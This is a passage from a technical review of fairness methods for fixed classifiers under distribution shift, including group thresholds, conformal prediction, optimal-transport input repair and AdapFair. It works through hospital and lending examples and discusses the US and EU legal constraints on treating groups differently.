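Restoring parity also doesn't depend on the type of shift, because the hospital can count the share flagged in its own records. However, the type of shift does affect the estimate of how many decisions will be wrong.

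### Estimating error without target labels

Under a group-wise prevalence shift, the vendor's error rates still hold, so the hospital can estimate its own error without waiting for outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan's formula adds up, over the groups,

group's share of patients × [q × (1 − TPR) + (1 − q) × FPR].

At the old thresholds, with equal numbers of women and men, this gives half of 11% plus half of 14%, or 12.5%. To compare other thresholds, the hospital needs the vendor's true and false positive rates at each of them, separately for women and men, which a single table of counts does not provide.

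The estimate can be badly wrong if the records of positive or negative patients have changed. In the earlier infection example, 40% of women were readmitted, but the model recognised the infected ones poorly and flagged only 30% of all women. From that 30%, the hospital would estimate a base rate of 29% and an error rate of 13%. The true error rate would be 22%, and the hospital could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled data.

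*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) notes that hospitals use different equipment, so patients with the same diagnosis can produce different data. This casts doubt on the assumption that inputs within each class stay the same. *RLSbench* (2023), a large benchmark that also lets those inputs change, found that adjusting for new base rates still brought consistent improvements. It doesn't establish how wrong the base-rate estimates can be when the assumption fails, and the only real protection against such errors is a sample of labelled patients.

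### What the experiments found

Asiaee and Aryan first tested the algorithm on synthetic data in which the two groups' base rates changed from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. They chose thresholds on one set of target data and measured the results on another.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
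| Group thresholds, uncorrected scores | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS with EM | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| Thresholds tuned on labelled target data | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

TAP-GPPS removed most of the parity gap but lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Changing the thresholds without correcting the scores did almost as well, and the difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The equalized-odds gap grew about fivefold. The classifier would have kept equalized odds under this shift with no intervention, so a user who resets thresholds for parity gives that property up.

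On the Adult census data, the algorithm reduced the parity gap in all three shifts they tried.

- With base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004 and accuracy from 0.855 to 0.850.
- With base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 0.846 to 0.821.
- With base rates of 0.08 and 0.45, the gap fell from 0.216 to 0.006, with an accuracy of 0.806 afterwards.

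Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when base rates are far apart. If two groups of equal size had base rates of 8% and 45%, even a perfect predictor would have to get at least 18.5% of its decisions wrong to accept the same share of each group.

Asiaee and Aryan created the Adult shifts by the resampling described earlier, which guaranteed that the method's assumption held. They also describe a test on a medical survey that would have used real differences between years, but report results only for Adult and the synthetic data. The experiments therefore show only that the algorithm works when its assumption is true.

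*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested group thresholds on real datasets without a shift and found practical problems. One model, trained on loans from the online lender Lending Club, predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. New thresholds brought that ratio to 0.97, but by raising the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. A user who checked only the ratio would have missed this increase. Part of it occurred because the software set the new thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives), whereas the original threshold was not set that way.

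In the same study, a random forest predicting students' results had a parity gap of 0.235. Fitting thresholds to the model's own training data widened the gap to 0.363, while fitting them to held-out data cut it to 0.007. The rural hospital should therefore fit thresholds to an adaptation sample, separate from its audit sample. In Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic data, about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05.

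### When the group is unknown at decision time

A lender may not know an applicant's sex, or may not be allowed to ask. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, present LinearPost, a method that can work without this information. It handles demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and works with more than two classes.

When a person's group is known, LinearPost for demographic parity uses a separate threshold for each group. When the group is unknown, a second model estimates the probability that the person belongs to each group, and LinearPost uses the average of the group thresholds, weighted by those probabilities. If the thresholds are 0.2 for women and 0.4 for men, a record that is 75% likely to be a woman's gets a threshold of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25.

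LinearPost finds the thresholds by solving a linear programme on unlabelled records. The programme minimises the expected error, calculated from the scores, while keeping the groups' acceptance rates within a tolerance α of each other. It counts each record partly towards each group. For equalized odds, the second model has to predict the group and the label together, so errors in the predicted labels can also cause unfairness.

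Xian and Zhao prove that, apart from sampling error, the gap in the population is at most α plus a term for the group predictor's error. That term is zero if the predictor is right on average among people with the same score and the same predicted chances of belonging to each group, even if it is often wrong about individuals. A predictor trained in the city may lose this property in a new place, so the user should fit or recalibrate it on people there whose group is known.

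In most of Xian and Zhao's experiments, LinearPost reached smaller gaps than methods that build fairness into training, though those methods were sometimes more accurate. The researchers fitted and tested LinearPost on data from the same populations, so the results provide little evidence of how it performs under a shift. They also warn that changing the threshold later does not preserve fairness, so a user who adjusts the acceptance rate because base rates have moved has to repeat the whole procedure.

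### Prediction sets under a shift

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single decision with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs only the model's scores and a labelled calibration sample. For each patient in the sample, the hospital calculates 1 minus the model's score for the true label, then finds the cutoff that 90% of these values don't exceed. If the cutoff is 0.75, a new patient with a readmission score of 0.1 gets the set "not readmitted", because the value for "readmitted" is 0.9, which is above the cutoff. A patient with a score of 0.4 gets both labels, and a doctor could decide.

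The share of sets that contain the true label is called *coverage*, and it can differ between groups. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C3F)*, address this under covariate shift by giving each group its own cutoff and reweighting the calibration cases to match the target. They state that coverage in a group falls short of its goal by at most

√((1 + B)/(2n) × log(2k/δ)),

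where n is the number of calibration cases in the group, k the number of groups, δ the accepted chance of failure, and B a limit on the variance of the weights. For two groups of 500 and δ = 0.05, a goal of 90% guarantees 83% with no shift and only 75% when B is 4, as in the earlier example of a hospital with many more older women. The proof is also incomplete, since a bound of this form normally requires a limit on the largest weight as well as on the variance. Alpay and Alpay list datasets and rival methods for an evaluation but report no results.

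Other recent methods assume less about the shift but don't guarantee equal coverage across groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) maintains overall coverage when the mix of subpopulations changes in an unknown way. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model on recent labelled data to find where an old model is likely to fail. Its guarantee is an average over the whole population, so coverage could be well below the target for women and above it for men.

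Equal coverage may not be the right aim. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave prediction sets to people making decisions and found that sets with equal coverage led to greater disparity between groups than sets that only met an overall coverage target. Making the sets equal in size worked better, probably because equal coverage requires larger sets for the group the model classifies less accurately, and a set that lists every label doesn't help the person deciding.

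### What thresholds can't recover

Thresholding uses only the order in which the score ranks people. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, describe this limit with the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. By choosing at random between thresholds, a user can reach any point in the convex hull of a group's curve, but no others.

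Equalized odds requires a pair of true and false positive rates that every group can reach, so the result is no better than the weakest group's performance, as *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out. If the infection leaves the model able to catch at most 60% of returning women at a false positive rate of 10%, the share of returning men it catches has to fall from 80% to 60%. The hospital could do this with the existing decisions by randomly skipping about 26% of flagged men and visiting 3% of unflagged men, but few doctors would agree to that.

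The hospital is even more limited if the vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions. To raise the share of women flagged from 17% to the men's 38%, it would have to pick 210 of the 830 unflagged women at random. Only 20 of the 830 will be readmitted, so the extra visits would reach about five of those 20.

A shift can do the same damage to a score. Suppose the rural laboratory reports a blood test in different units, and the model now gives nearly every woman a score of 0.99. If the unrounded scores still differ and keep their order, a new threshold can solve the problem. If the scores are tied, the hospital would have to choose at random which quarter of the women to flag. It would then reach 25 of every 100 women who will be readmitted, instead of the 88 in the table above, and the parity gap would still be zero. No threshold can restore the ranking, but converting the test results back to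 the old units before they reach the model would.

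## Changing the inputs of one group by optimal transport

A preprocessor can use a person's whole record, while a threshold uses only the score. Wang and colleagues designed an early preprocessor for fixed classifiers that changes only the inputs of the group that does worse on the chosen fairness measure. It first finds a distribution of inputs that would close the gap between groups, then alters individual records so that the group as a whole has that distribution.

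### The distribution to aim for

Wang and colleagues call this target a *counterfactual distribution*. It is an input distribution for the worse-off group that minimizes the chosen disparity while the classifier, the other group and the probability of each label given the inputs stay fixed.

One group's inputs can be changed to match the other group's distribution. If women's records had the same distribution as men's, a classifier that doesn't use sex would accept the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. But this change can widen the gap in error rates. In an example with two input features, Wang and colleagues show that it raises the gap in false positive rates from 25.1% to 43.6%, while a different target distribution brings the gap to zero.

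A simpler invented example shows how copying can backfire. A lender refuses anyone its classifier predicts will default, and the classifier predicts default for everyone who missed a payment last year. A positive decision is a refusal, so the false positive rate is the share refused among people who would repay. Last year, 40% of women and 60% of men missed a payment. Of those who did, 30% of the women and 80% of the men would default, as would 10% of everyone else. The men's false positive rate is 25%.

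| Women's inputs | Share with a missed payment | Women's false positive rate | Gap with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 40% | 34.1% | 9.1 points |
| Copied from the men | 60% | 53.8% | 28.8 points |
| Counterfactual distribution | 30% | 25.0% | 0 |

A missed payment is a much weaker sign of default in these women than in the men. If the women's records were changed to match the men's, more women would have a missed payment on record, so the lender would refuse more women who would repay.

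Wang and colleagues also prove that if a gap remains under the counterfactual distribution, labels must depend on inputs differently in the two groups. If they depended on inputs in the same way, copying the other group's inputs would make the groups identical in everything that affects the fairness measure. The gap would then be zero, so the counterfactual distribution, which is the best one, would leave no gap either. The converse doesn't hold, because in the lending example the gap closes even though labels depend on inputs differently. The result also isn't useful for demographic parity, which doesn't involve labels.

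### Finding it by reweighting

The search starts from a sample of the worse-off group and gives each person a weight. At each step, the algorithm calculates every person's *influence*, which is how fast the disparity would grow if records like theirs became slightly more common. For the false positive rate (FPR), the influence of a record x is

(1 − η(x)) × (h(x) − FPR)/(1 − p),

where h(x) is the decision (1 or 0), η(x) is the chance that a person in this group with record x is positive, and p is the group's base rate. For women with a missed payment, this gives 0.7 × (1 − 0.341)/0.82 = 0.56. For the other women, it gives 0.9 × (0 − 0.341)/0.82 = −0.37. If the share of women with a missed payment grew by mixing in 1% more of them, the false positive rate would rise by about 0.56 points.

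The algorithm then multiplies each weight by 1 − ε × influence, where ε is a small step size, and resamples people according to the new weights. Among small changes of the same size, this reweighting reduces the gap the most. With ε = 0.1, the share of women with a missed payment falls from 40% to 37.8%, and the gap falls from 9.1 points to 7.1. The algorithm then recalculates the influences and repeats these steps until the gap stops falling.

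For demographic parity, the influence is the decision minus the group's acceptance rate, so the user needs no labels. For error rates, the user has to estimate η(x) from labelled people in the new population, which means fitting a new predictive model. A hospital with enough data to fit that model well could perhaps build its own classifier, so the method makes most sense where a contract or a regulator prevents replacing the old one.

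The algorithm only reweights records already in the sample, so it can't create new ones. This matters in the example of the rural laboratory that reports a blood test in different units. If every woman's result is in the new units, reweighting won't change that, and the classifier will still treat the results as if they were in the old units. A transformation learned with gradients from the classifier can instead produce values that nobody in the sample has.

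### Assigning altered records to people

Reweighting changes a sample, but a lender has to decide about individuals. Wang and colleagues therefore solve an optimal transport problem, which finds the cheapest way to turn the real distribution into the counterfactual one. Let γᵢⱼ be the share of the group that moves from record i to record j. The solution minimises

the sum over all i and j of cost(i, j) × γᵢⱼ,

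where the shares leaving each record i add up to its real frequency, and those arriving at each record j add up to its counterfactual frequency. The user chooses the costs and can set a very high one for changes that seem unacceptable. A person with record i then receives record j with probability γᵢⱼ divided by the frequency of i.

In the lending example, the optimal plan deletes the missed payment from the records of a quarter of the women who have one. These women all have the same record, so the lender has to pick that quarter at random. If the records also showed how late each payment was, the lender could pick the women whose payments were only a few days late, because their records are closest to a clean one.

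Moving someone's inputs doesn't change whether they will repay, so a preprocessor built from a distribution with no gap may still leave one. Of 1,000 women, 820 would repay. The original classifier refuses 280 of these, and the preprocessor gets 70 of those approved. The other 210 are still refused, so the women's false positive rate is 25.6%, not 25%. The remaining difference is small here, but a user should measure the gap after the mapping, using people's real outcomes, and not rely on the figure from the reweighted sample. The lender also now refuses only 50% of the women who would default, down from 67%, while it still refuses 92% of the men who would default.

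A transport plan covers only the records in the sample used to fit it. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, point out that solving the problem again whenever new people arrive is inefficient. They extend the plan to new records with a smooth function that satisfies cyclical monotonicity. With a single input such as income, this means that a person who starts with more than someone else in the same group never ends up with less. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, instead fit plans on a grid of values, using a small sample with known group membership, and apply them to a much larger archive. Neither paper shows that an old plan will work in a changed population, because the first assumes that no distribution shift occurs after fitting and the second requires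 the sample and the archive to come from the same stable population.

Both of these methods also move the two groups to a midpoint between them. If the median woman earns $30,000 and the median man earns $40,000, both get a recorded income of $35,000. When all inputs match in this way, any classifier that doesn't use sex satisfies demographic parity, including a fixed one. But the man may lose a loan as a result, which Wang and colleagues avoid by leaving his record unchanged. Transport methods generally have trouble with small groups. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024) addresses repairs that suffer because a group has too few people in the data, and proposes a rule for deciding when to stop collecting data from each group.

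### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Wang and colleagues tested their preprocessor on the Adult census data and COMPAS. They report its effect on accuracy as a change in AUC (also called AUROC). For the Adult data, this is the chance that a random woman with a high income scores higher than a random woman without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Gap repaired on Adult | Gap before | Gap after | Women's AUC before | Women's AUC after |
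|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.178 | −0.007 | 0.895 | 0.758 |
| False negative rate | 0.161 | 0.004 | 0.895 | 0.880 |

When the target is the false negative rate, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 10.5% to 12%. For demographic parity, it more than doubles, to 24.2%. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as minor, which is reasonable for the false negative rate, but few lenders would agree for demographic parity.

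A separate threshold for women could have closed the parity gap without changing their AUC, since it doesn't alter the ranking. If a higher score means a higher chance of a high income, the threshold would also make fewer errors than transport, because picking the women with the highest scores minimizes errors for any given share predicted to have a high income. A user with access to good scores therefore has little reason to use transport for demographic parity.

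Transport is easier to justify when the vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions. In the earlier hospital example, choosing extra women at random reached only about five of the 20 unflagged women who will be readmitted. A transport plan would tend to select women whose records resemble those of flagged women, so it would probably reach more of the 20. How many more depends on whether the transport cost reflects medical risk.

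On COMPAS, the gap in false negative rates fell only from 0.137 to 0.088. The rest of the gap could remain because inputs relate to reoffending differently in the two groups. The theorem supports that conclusion only for the smallest gap that any distribution could achieve, and the reweighting algorithm may have stopped before reaching it. The gap could also remain because the algorithm is limited to the records in its sample, or because the mapping does not change people's real outcomes.

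None of these results shows how the method performs in a new population. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the classifier and fitted the repair on data from the same distribution, so they did not test the situation that motivates the method, in which a hospital buys a model trained on data from a different population. The results do show that the preprocessor can reduce a gap already present in the source domain.

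A successful repair may not last, either. A fixed preprocessor followed by a fixed classifier acts as another fixed classifier, so the earlier conclusions about which measures survive a shift also apply to the pair. If more women default but the records of defaulters and non-defaulters stay the same, the repaired false positive rate stays at 25.6%. If a recession instead raises the share of women with a missed payment from 40% to 60%, and the chance of default for each record stays the same, the preprocessor still clears only a quarter of those women. The women's false positive rate rises to 40.4%, 15.4 points above the men's, and the lender would have to fit the transport plan again.

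### Deciding on altered facts

On Adult, the repair raises the share of women recorded as married from 18% to 39%. At least 21 in every 100 women, or about a quarter of unmarried women, therefore have a false marital status when the classifier evaluates them.

Like a different threshold, the false entry is only a way to change the output of a model that gives too much weight to marriage. But it also makes the record inaccurate, which changing the threshold does not, and it could affect decisions unrelated to the classifier if staff store the altered version or a doctor reads it. A user should keep the altered copy separate and discard it once the classifier has run.

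Random assignment is harder to defend to the people it affects. In the lending example, 400 of 1,000 women have the same missed payment, and the lender accepts 100 of those 400 and refuses the other 300. A refused woman could apply again and might get a better draw, unless the lender fixes the draw for each applicant. Some methods in the previous section also use random draws, but a lender with continuous scores can usually set a threshold instead.

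Random draws and altered records also complicate explanations. Regulation B (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants their reasons or tell them how to get them. "You missed a payment" is true for each of the 300 refused women, but the lender accepted 100 others with the same record because of a random draw. If the preprocessor has changed several entries, a reason calculated from the altered record may not be true of the applicant. The lender could explain the original classifier's output and disclose the adjustment separately, but few applicants would find this easy to follow.

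The counterfactual distribution can be useful even if nobody alters any records. If closing a gap would require twice as many married women, the model probably relies heavily on marital status. A buyer could take that finding to the vendor and ask for a different model.

### Whether the law allows different treatment

A preprocessor that changes only one group's inputs treats people with the same record differently because of their group. In the lending example, a woman with a missed payment has a 25% chance of getting a loan, while a man with the same record has no chance.

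American employment law comes close to banning this method. The U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to adjust people's scores on job-related tests, use different cutoffs for them or otherwise change their results because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This would also rule out group thresholds. Changing the inputs instead of the score probably wouldn't avoid the ban, at least if a court regards the classifier as a test.

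On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule removing the long-standing "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that test, a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group disproportionately. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on July 21, and the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender that deletes missed payments only from women's records would create such evidence. The rule also stops lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which lenders have used to widen access to credit for disadvantaged groups. The marital status repair has a further problem in lending, because the Act prohibits discrimination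 by marital status.

This position may not be final. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Claims based on effects also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

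New Jersey has recently adopted such a rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A mortgage lender with a biased fixed classifier could therefore face a legal claim whether it leaves the classifier alone or corrects it by group.

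EU equal-treatment law generally forbids treating people less favourably because of sex or ethnic origin, but it allows some positive action to compensate for disadvantage. Whether a preprocessor counts as positive action would depend on the setting and on how well the user can justify it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires personal data to be accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a method that works by making records false.

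Amendments to the EU's AI Act that came into force in July 2026 make it easier to use sensitive data for this purpose, but don't settle whether treating groups differently is lawful. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that deployers as well as developers may, in exceptional cases, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin and health but not sex, so repairing women's data would not need the new permission.

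A repair by ethnic group would need this legal permission, but one of the conditions doesn't suit such a repair. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the user has to delete the data once the bias has been corrected. A group-specific preprocessor needs each person's group at every decision, so the correction is never finished. A lender might argue that it can comply by deleting each applicant's ethnicity after the decision. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring now begin on December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

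### Who gains and who loses

Wang and colleagues answer the objection about unequal treatment by arguing that their preprocessor affects only the worse-off group and, on average, benefits it. This is an advantage over moving both groups to a midpoint. In the lending example, the decision doesn't change for any man, and 100 more women get loans.

An average benefit can still leave some women worse off. Of the 100 women with new loans, 70 will repay and 30 will default, and defaulting may damage their credit for years. On Adult, the repair is meant to help women, but it also makes the model much worse at distinguishing those with high incomes from those without, with AUC falling from 0.895 to 0.758. Whether women gain overall depends on how much an extra acceptance helps and how much a wrong one harms, and the size of the fairness gap doesn't measure either.

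The claim that nobody else is affected holds only if the user can make more positive decisions. A lender with money to spare can grant 100 more loans. If the rural hospital has enough nurses for only 550 visits, every extra visit to a woman means one fewer to a man.

Which group counts as worse off also depends on the measure. If a positive COMPAS prediction means that a defendant will reoffend, a false negative is a reoffender whom the model rated low-risk. The group with more false negatives therefore gets undeserved leniency more often. Closing the gap by changing only that group's inputs would leave it worse off, because the model would rate more of its members high-risk.

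## Training an input transformation through the fixed classifier

Unlike the transport method of Wang, Ustun and Calmon, Huang and colleagues' AdapFair uses the classifier's gradients, which show how a person's score would respond to a small change in their record. With gradients, the user can search directly for the changes that give the fairest and most accurate scores.

### What AdapFair minimises

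AdapFair trains two transformations, T₀ for one group and T₁ for the other. A woman's record x becomes T₀(x), a man's becomes T₁(x), and the fixed classifier scores the altered records. Training looks for the pair of transformations that minimises

λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores.

The classification loss is low when people with a positive label get high scores and everyone else gets low ones. A higher λ gives more weight to accuracy.

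The Wasserstein distance is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions of scores. Huang and colleagues call this strong demographic parity, because the same share of each group is then above any threshold. A hospital that raised its threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 would keep parity, whereas it would have to reset group thresholds chosen for one acceptance level. But the method may reduce accuracy by equalising scores at thresholds the hospital will never use.

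Both transformations are *normalizing flows*, which are chains of simple, reversible functions. One function might increase a patient's recorded blood pressure by an amount that depends on her age. Since her age stays the same, anyone who knows the function can subtract that amount. The altered record therefore contains all the information in the original, but the classifier may not be able to use it. For example, multiplying every input by 0.001 is also reversible, but it would give everyone nearly the same score.

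Huang and colleagues compared flows with an ordinary neural network on synthetic data. With the same number and size of layers, the ordinary network was clearly less accurate at the same level of fairness. After they tuned its layers, it did about as well as the flows, though a small change in the data harmed it more.

### One training step

Each step of the algorithm goes through the same sequence.

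1. Transform every record in the adaptation sample and pass it to the fixed classifier, which returns a score.
2. Calculate the squared difference between each score in one group and each score in the other.
3. Find a cheap way of matching the two sets of scores. The average squared difference between matched scores is the fairness loss.
4. Compare the scores with the true labels to get the classification loss, and combine the two losses using λ.
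5. Work backwards to find how the total loss depends on each parameter of the transformations. This is a product of three quantities: how the loss changes with a score, how the score changes with the altered record, and how the altered record changes with the parameter. The classifier supplies the middle one.
6. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, leaving the classifier as it is.

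For example, a classifier with one input x might score people by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and accept those who score at least 0.5, which means x ≥ 0. Suppose the sample has two women with inputs of −1.5 and −0.5 and two men with inputs of −0.5 and 0.5. The women score 0.18 and 0.38, and the men score 0.38 and 0.62. Matching the lower-scoring woman with the lower-scoring man, and the higher-scoring woman with the higher-scoring man, gives a fairness loss of 0.049.

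Suppose each transformation can only add a constant to its group's inputs. With λ = 0 and a step size of 1, the first step adds 0.09 to the women's inputs and subtracts 0.10 from the men's. Further steps bring the groups closer until their scores match. Unlike the transport method, AdapFair can therefore leave men worse off.

Step 3 takes the most computation. With 1,000 people in each group, solving it exactly by linear programming means choosing a million matching shares. Huang and colleagues use the *Sinkhorn approximation*, which adds a small reward for spreading each person's share over several matches. The problem then has a single solution that a standard optimiser finds quickly and that changes smoothly with the scores, as step 5 requires. The result approaches the exact distance as the reward shrinks to zero. When each person has a single score, a user could also get the exact distance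 by sorting both groups' scores and matching them in order, as in the example. The approximation is more useful when a classifier gives each person a score for each of many classes.

### Other fairness measures and unknown groups

For equal opportunity, the fairness loss compares only the scores of people whose true label is positive. For equalized odds, it adds the same comparison for people whose label is negative. The transformation still has to apply to everyone in a group, because nobody knows a new patient's label when the classifier scores her.

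These versions use less data. If 30% of 500 women and 30% of 500 men are readmitted, the equal-opportunity loss compares 150 women with 150 men. Two samples of that size would differ somewhat even if they came from identical populations. A flexible transformation can remove this chance difference from the sample and still leave a gap among new patients.

Separate transformations also require the user to know each person's group at every decision. A single transformation avoids this because only the fairness loss uses group membership, and only during training. But it leaves fewer ways to close a gap between groups. Suppose that in the one-feature example, the women's inputs are normally distributed with mean −1 and the men's with mean 0, both with variance 1. A continuous, reversible transformation of one number either preserves everyone's order or reverses it, so the classifier can accept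 equal shares of women and men only by accepting everyone or nobody.

A transformation that need not be reversible could also make the classifier accept everyone whose input is between −1.5 and 0.5 and refuse everyone else. This accepts 62% of each group, but it is a bad option because it refuses the people with the highest inputs. With more features, a single transformation can do better, for example by weakening features that differ a lot between the groups but predict the label poorly.

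### What the user has to supply

AdapFair needs an adaptation sample with labels and group membership. It also needs gradients from its "black box" classifier, so the rural hospital would need the vendor's cooperation.

Even with full access, gradient training doesn't work for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, which are common in lending. These models give the same score to every record in a small region, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and training gets no signal about which way to move a record. Neural networks can have a similar problem after a severe shift. If the laboratory's new units push nearly every woman's score to 0.99, the scores respond to changes about 25 times more weakly than they would at 0.5, and the fairness loss gives little guidance. The classification loss still gives a strong signal when such a score is wrong, but the hospital needs labels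 to compute it.

A user can estimate gradients from predictions by changing one input at a time and measuring how the score changes. For a record with 20 inputs, this takes 21 queries. Training for 500 steps on 1,000 people would require the hospital to send the vendor 10.5 million queries.

Training seems not to need labels in one case, when λ = 0 and the fairness criterion is demographic parity. The classification loss then disappears, and the fairness loss uses only scores and group membership, so the hospital could train the transformations before it knows who was readmitted. But giving every patient a score of 0.2 would then minimize the loss, because every group would have the same score distribution. A flow can't make different records identical, but it can move them so close together that their scores hardly differ.

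The hospital could instead penalise scores that differ from the ones the classifier originally gave. This works if the original scores are still good, and fails if the shift has made them useless. Without labels, the hospital can't tell which is true.

### When a transformation is only a threshold

With the normal distributions above, the fixed classifier accepts 16% of women and 50% of men. Adding 1 to every woman's input gives women the same distribution as men, so the classifier then accepts 50% of each group. The lender could accept the same women by leaving their inputs unchanged and lowering the threshold for women from 0 to −1.

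Other solutions close the gap equally well. Adding 0.5 to the women's inputs and subtracting 0.5 from the men's makes the classifier accept 31% of each group, just as thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 would. The fairness loss is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them.

This equivalence extends to records with many features. If a transformation keeps the scores within each group in the same order, a threshold for each group can reproduce its decisions at any acceptance level, without computing gradients or altering records. A transformation can improve on thresholds only by changing that order. Reordering can't improve accuracy if the scores already rank people by their true chance of a positive label, so preprocessing improves on thresholds only where the ranking is poor, as it may be after a shift.

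Suppose a model adds a woman's age in decades to her blood-test result, and a higher total means a higher risk. One woman is 80 and has a result of 2, and another is 40 and has a result of 3.

| | Test result | Total in old units | Total in new units (18 times larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 80 | 2 | 10 | 44 |
| Woman aged 40 | 3 | 7 | 58 |

In the new units, the test result outweighs age, so the younger woman appears to be at higher risk. Changing the threshold cannot correct this order, because any threshold that flags the older woman now flags the younger one too. Dividing the test result by 18 restores the correct order.

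A hospital that knows about the units can convert them exactly without labels, so it doesn't need AdapFair for this repair. A learned transformation makes more sense when the cause is unknown or hard to describe, such as a new scanner that changes contrast more in some parts of an image than in others. Even then, the repair may have little to do with group membership, so the hospital could first train the transformation for accuracy and then measure the remaining fairness gap.

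### The combination is a new model

As in the transport method, the transformation and the fixed classifier act together as one classifier. In a neural network, this amounts to adding new first layers and freezing the rest. "Without retraining" means only that the vendor's parameters stay the same. The user still has to collect data, run an optimiser and choose λ, and then test the combined classifier, because the vendor's error rates no longer describe the model used on patients.

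Each step of training a preprocessor through a fixed classifier takes about two-thirds as much computation as a step of training the classifier itself, plus the computation for the preprocessor. Ordinary training has three parts that take roughly equal computation: calculating the scores, passing gradients back through the layers, and working out how to change each parameter. Training a preprocessor skips only the last part for the fixed classifier. The reduction can be larger if the preprocessor is small and needs less data and fewer steps. Several hospitals can also share one large model, each with its own preprocessor, and a hospital can undo a bad correction by switching its preprocessor off.

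Good results alone don't show how much of the original model's knowledge the combination uses. A very flexible transformation could predict from each record whether the patient will be readmitted, then replace the records of those it expects to be readmitted with one that the classifier always flags, and all other records with one that it never flags. The fixed classifier would then contribute nothing. The user therefore needs to compare the combination with a small new model trained on the same adaptation sample.

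A transformation can't always recover lost information. If two women have the same record, a fixed transformation gives them the same altered record, and the classifier gives them the same score. If the rural laboratory doesn't perform the blood test, the preprocessor can fill in a typical result, but it can predict whose result would have been high only if other inputs are related to the missing one.

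When the way labels depend on inputs changes, the records may still contain enough information for accurate predictions. After the new heart drug is introduced, the preprocessor could learn to make the records of heart patients look less risky. But it has to learn this from labelled records of patients who have had the drug, which is the same data the hospital would need to retrain the model.

### Results without a shift

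Huang and colleagues tested AdapFair on images of skin lesions, using DenseNet-201, a large image classifier, to detect one kind of skin disease. The uncorrected model classified 74.9% of images correctly. They compared groups by skin tone, age and sex in turn.

| Groups compared | Share of test images with the disease in each group | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
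| Skin tone | 34% and 56% | 0.171 | 0.047 | 74.8% |
| Age | 62% and 19% | 0.310 | 0.035 | 66.0% |
| Sex | 43% and 42% | 0.117 | 0.062 | 75.9% |

The correction for skin tone removed nearly three-quarters of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The correction for age lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. A model that found no disease in any image would be right 57.5% of the time, so the age correction removed about half of the classifier's advantage over that baseline.

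Much of this loss comes from the choice of demographic parity. The disease is over three times as common in one age group as in the other, so any predictor must get at least 18% of its decisions wrong to bring the gap down to 0.035. For skin tone, the minimum is 7%. A hospital that wanted equally reliable diagnoses for young and old would have little reason to require equal rates of positive diagnoses. The equal-opportunity version would suit it better, but the results for skin images cover only demographic parity.

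They also tested the method on three tables of data, about law students, patients and crime in American communities. The results below show each method's best accuracy with a parity gap under 0.1, except for the unconstrained classifier, which didn't meet this limit. "Matched records" gives both groups the same distribution of inputs and then applies a fixed classifier.

| Accuracy (parity gap) | Crime | Law students | Patients |
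|---|---|---|---|
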